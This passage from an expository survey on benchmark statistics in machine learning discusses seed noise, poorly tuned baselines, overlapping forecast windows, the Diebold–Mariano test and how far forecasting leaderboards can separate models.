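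Seed noise can be much larger on datasets not used for training. *Efficient and real-time polyp segmentation* reports five training runs of a small network for colonoscopy images. The standard deviation of the Dice score was 0.005 to 0.006 on the two datasets used for training, but 0.014 and 0.020 on two others. With a standard deviation of 0.020, a new model that is only as good as the baseline would still score at least 0.01 higher about 36% of the time if each were trained once.

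### A significant gain can still be unfair

Neither kind of noise accounts for a poorly tuned baseline. As described earlier, Auto3DSeg's SegResNet gained about four Dice points on a fold of KiTS when Isensee and colleagues gave it better settings and more computing power. Suppose a paper used the default version as the baseline for a new model that was only as good as the improved version. With the standard deviation and correlation from the worked example, a gap of 0.04 on 62 scans gives a false-claim probability below 0.1%, and a larger test set would lower it further. New seeds or patients would probably confirm this unfair gain, because the baseline really is worse with its default settings.

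This also limits what we can conclude about the 47% of segmentation papers that pass. A badly configured baseline increases the gap, which makes a paper more likely to pass. Some of the largest and most significant gains may therefore come from the least fair comparisons, and the survey's formula can't distinguish these from real improvements.

One could treat tuning as another source of noise and repeat the comparison with different hyperparameters. *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* (2026) does this in a neighbouring field, the detection of unusual values in data. Varying the hyperparameters made the rankings substantially less certain. Adding datasets made them more stable, but only up to a point, because the other sources of variation remained. Choosing a favourable benchmark could not alone easily make consistently weak algorithms look competitive.

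### Thousands of forecast windows

In forecasting, sampling noise can matter even when the test set looks large. The four months of test data in ETTh1 give 2,785 windows at a horizon of 96 hours, but these windows overlap, and Ait Yahia and colleagues describe them as "strongly dependent". A storm that disrupts electricity use for a day affects more than a hundred consecutive windows, so a model that handles the storm well has lower error in all of them.

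The cost of this dependence is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let ρ_k be the correlation between the two models' difference in error on one window and their difference on the window k steps later. For a long series, n windows are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+2\sum_{k\ge 1}\rho_k}$$

independent ones. Suppose that the difference in error at each hour is independent of every other hour and is the same whichever window the forecast comes from. Two windows that start k hours apart share H − k of their H forecast hours, so the correlation is 1 − k/H. The denominator then adds up to exactly H. For ETTh1, 2,785 windows are worth 2,785/96, or about 29.

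This is close to the number of forecast periods that fit into the test data without overlapping:

| Dataset | Windows, horizon 96 | Separate periods | Windows, horizon 720 | Separate periods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | 2,785 | 30 | 2,161 | 4 |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | 11,425 | 120 | 10,801 | 16 |
| Weather | 10,444 | 109 | 9,820 | 14 |
| Electricity | 5,165 | 54 | 4,541 | 7 |
| Traffic | 3,413 | 36 | 2,789 | 4 |
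| Exchange | 1,422 | 15 | 798 | 2 |

The true number may be lower still, because one model often does better for weeks at a time. Having many series helps somewhat, but the 321 customers in Electricity share the same holidays and much of the same weather.

*When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (Shi, Zhang and Shi, 2026) reports a similar effect in recognising what a person is doing from sensor recordings. Nearly four times as many test rows gave only 1.75 to 1.94 times as much information.

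Overlapping windows still help by making the average error steadier. *QuitoBench* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, criticises GIFT-Eval for using only one or two windows per series on some long-horizon tasks, because the score then depends heavily on where those windows start. QuitoBench tests a model at every possible starting point, but this doesn't create new events to forecast. At one horizon, QuitoBench takes 303 windows from a test period of about 590 steps, which has room for only two non-overlapping forecasts. Its 1,290 test series provide more independent evidence than the extra windows do.

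### The Diebold–Mariano test

Economists have long had a test for this situation. Diebold and Mariano proposed it in 1995. For each test window t, let d_t be the error of one model minus the error of the other. The test divides the mean difference by an estimate of its standard error that allows for the overlap:

$$\text{DM}=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left(\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k\right)/n}}$$

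Here γ̂₀ is the variance of the differences, and γ̂_k is the covariance between differences k windows apart. If each forecast covers h steps and a new one starts at every step, forecasts that start h or more steps apart have no steps in common, so the sum stops at h − 1. An ordinary t-test would leave out this sum of covariances.

Suppose a new model lowers the MSE on ETTh1 by 0.005 at a horizon of 96, and the differences across windows have a standard deviation of 0.05. (These numbers are invented.) If we treat the 2,785 windows as independent, the standard error is 0.00095 and the gain is 5.3 standard errors, which looks conclusive. With 29 effective windows, the standard error is 0.0093 and the gain is only about half a standard error. Two equally good models would show a gain at least this large about 30% of the time.

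With few separate periods, the test itself becomes unreliable. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), an economics paper, applies a standard correction that multiplies the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

For ETTh1, this factor is 0.97 at a horizon of 96 but 0.67 at 720. At 720, the researcher would also have to estimate 719 covariances from a test period that fits only four non-overlapping forecasts, and the estimated variance can come out negative. No correction can make up for that lack of data. A longer test period or more datasets would help, which is why the Friedman and sign tests described earlier count each dataset once.

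*SLiDE* (2026), which presents a forecaster that uses outside inputs such as weather forecasts, averages each window's error over five seeds and then applies the Diebold–Mariano test, with the cut-off adjusted for the spacing of the windows. On a dataset of shop sales, every test sample covers the same dates for a different group of products, so the paper tests across product groups instead. That test treats the groups as independent, although a public holiday would affect sales in many of them at once.

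*Hopformer* (2026), which introduces another forecaster, reports the spread between windows and the spread between seeds separately. The spread between windows mostly reflects how hard each period is to forecast, not how uncertain the average is. To estimate that uncertainty, the paper resamples blocks of time and compares both models on the same blocks.

### How much seeds matter in forecasting

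More forecasting papers now report several seeds. Two recent ones give enough detail to compare the gain with the spread between runs. OrangeTree combines linear models with decision trees, and TimeFT is a model that represents a series by its frequencies. These are MSEs averaged over the four usual horizons:

| Model | Dataset | Model's MSE | Best rival's MSE | Gain | Standard deviation between seeds |
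| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OrangeTree | ETTh1 | 0.432 | 0.438 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| OrangeTree | ETTm1 | 0.366 | 0.377 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| OrangeTree | Weather | 0.234 | 0.242 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| TimeFT | ETTh1 | 0.417 | 0.412 | −0.005 | 0.006 |
| TimeFT | ETTh2 | 0.358 | 0.363 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| TimeFT | ETTm1 | 0.348 | 0.360 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| TimeFT | ETTm2 | 0.255 | 0.256 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
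| TimeFT | Weather | 0.232 | 0.228 | −0.004 | 0.003 |
| TimeFT | Electricity | 0.165 | 0.170 | 0.005 | 0.004 |

*OrangeTree* (2026) stresses that the model's average still beats the baselines on ETTh1, but the gain of 0.006 is less than one standard error if the best baseline's score comes from a single run with a similar spread. Seed noise is unlikely to explain the gains on ETTm1 and Weather. In *Rethinking Time Series Tokenization from a Frequency Perspective* (2026), which introduces TimeFT, only the gain on ETTm1 is clearly larger than the spread of both models.

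*CLAIR* (2026) presents a forecaster built on a language model and examines the four datasets where its gains over similar models were small. Averaged over three runs, the forecaster had lower error in 12 of 16 comparisons, but only five of the 95% confidence intervals for the gain lay entirely above zero. If the models were equally good, we would expect fewer than one such interval, so some of the gains are probably more than seed noise. However, all comparisons on a given dataset use the same few months of test data, and the intervals don't account for the sampling noise in that data.

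The way results from different seeds are reported can change within a single project. *Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers* (2025) reprints an older comparison that reported its developers' model using its best seed. The main comparison now averages three seeds on seven of its eight datasets, with standard deviations between 0.001 and 0.005 for the new model.

### What a leaderboard can separate

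The same problem affects leaderboards for pre-trained forecasters. GIFT-Eval's 97 tasks come from only 28 datasets, and results on the same dataset tend to be correlated. Sikder and Pillutla (2026), in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, calculated that two models on GIFT-Eval must truly differ by at least 6.8 places in average rank for a test at the 5% level to detect the difference 80% of the time. Adjacent models in the top ten are typically 0.91 places apart, and none of the nine adjacent pairs differed significantly after correction for multiple tests. Separating typical adjacent models would take about 48 times as many datasets.

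Larger gaps can still be real. Chronos-2's lead over Auto-ARIMA, described earlier, is far bigger than the gaps between neighbours at the top. On BOOM, a leaderboard with 2,554 series, Sikder and Pillutla could separate all nine neighbouring pairs when they counted each series as independent, and five when they grouped the series into 23 domains.

They also reran four open models with less history. Cutting the input to 512 steps raised the error of TimesFM-2.5 and Toto by 15% and that of Moirai-2.0 by 6%, while the effect on Chronos-Bolt was too small to establish. The errors of the top ten models on GIFT-Eval span about 12% on the same tasks. The leaderboard doesn't record how much history each model received, so no statistical analysis of its published scores could have revealed this effect.
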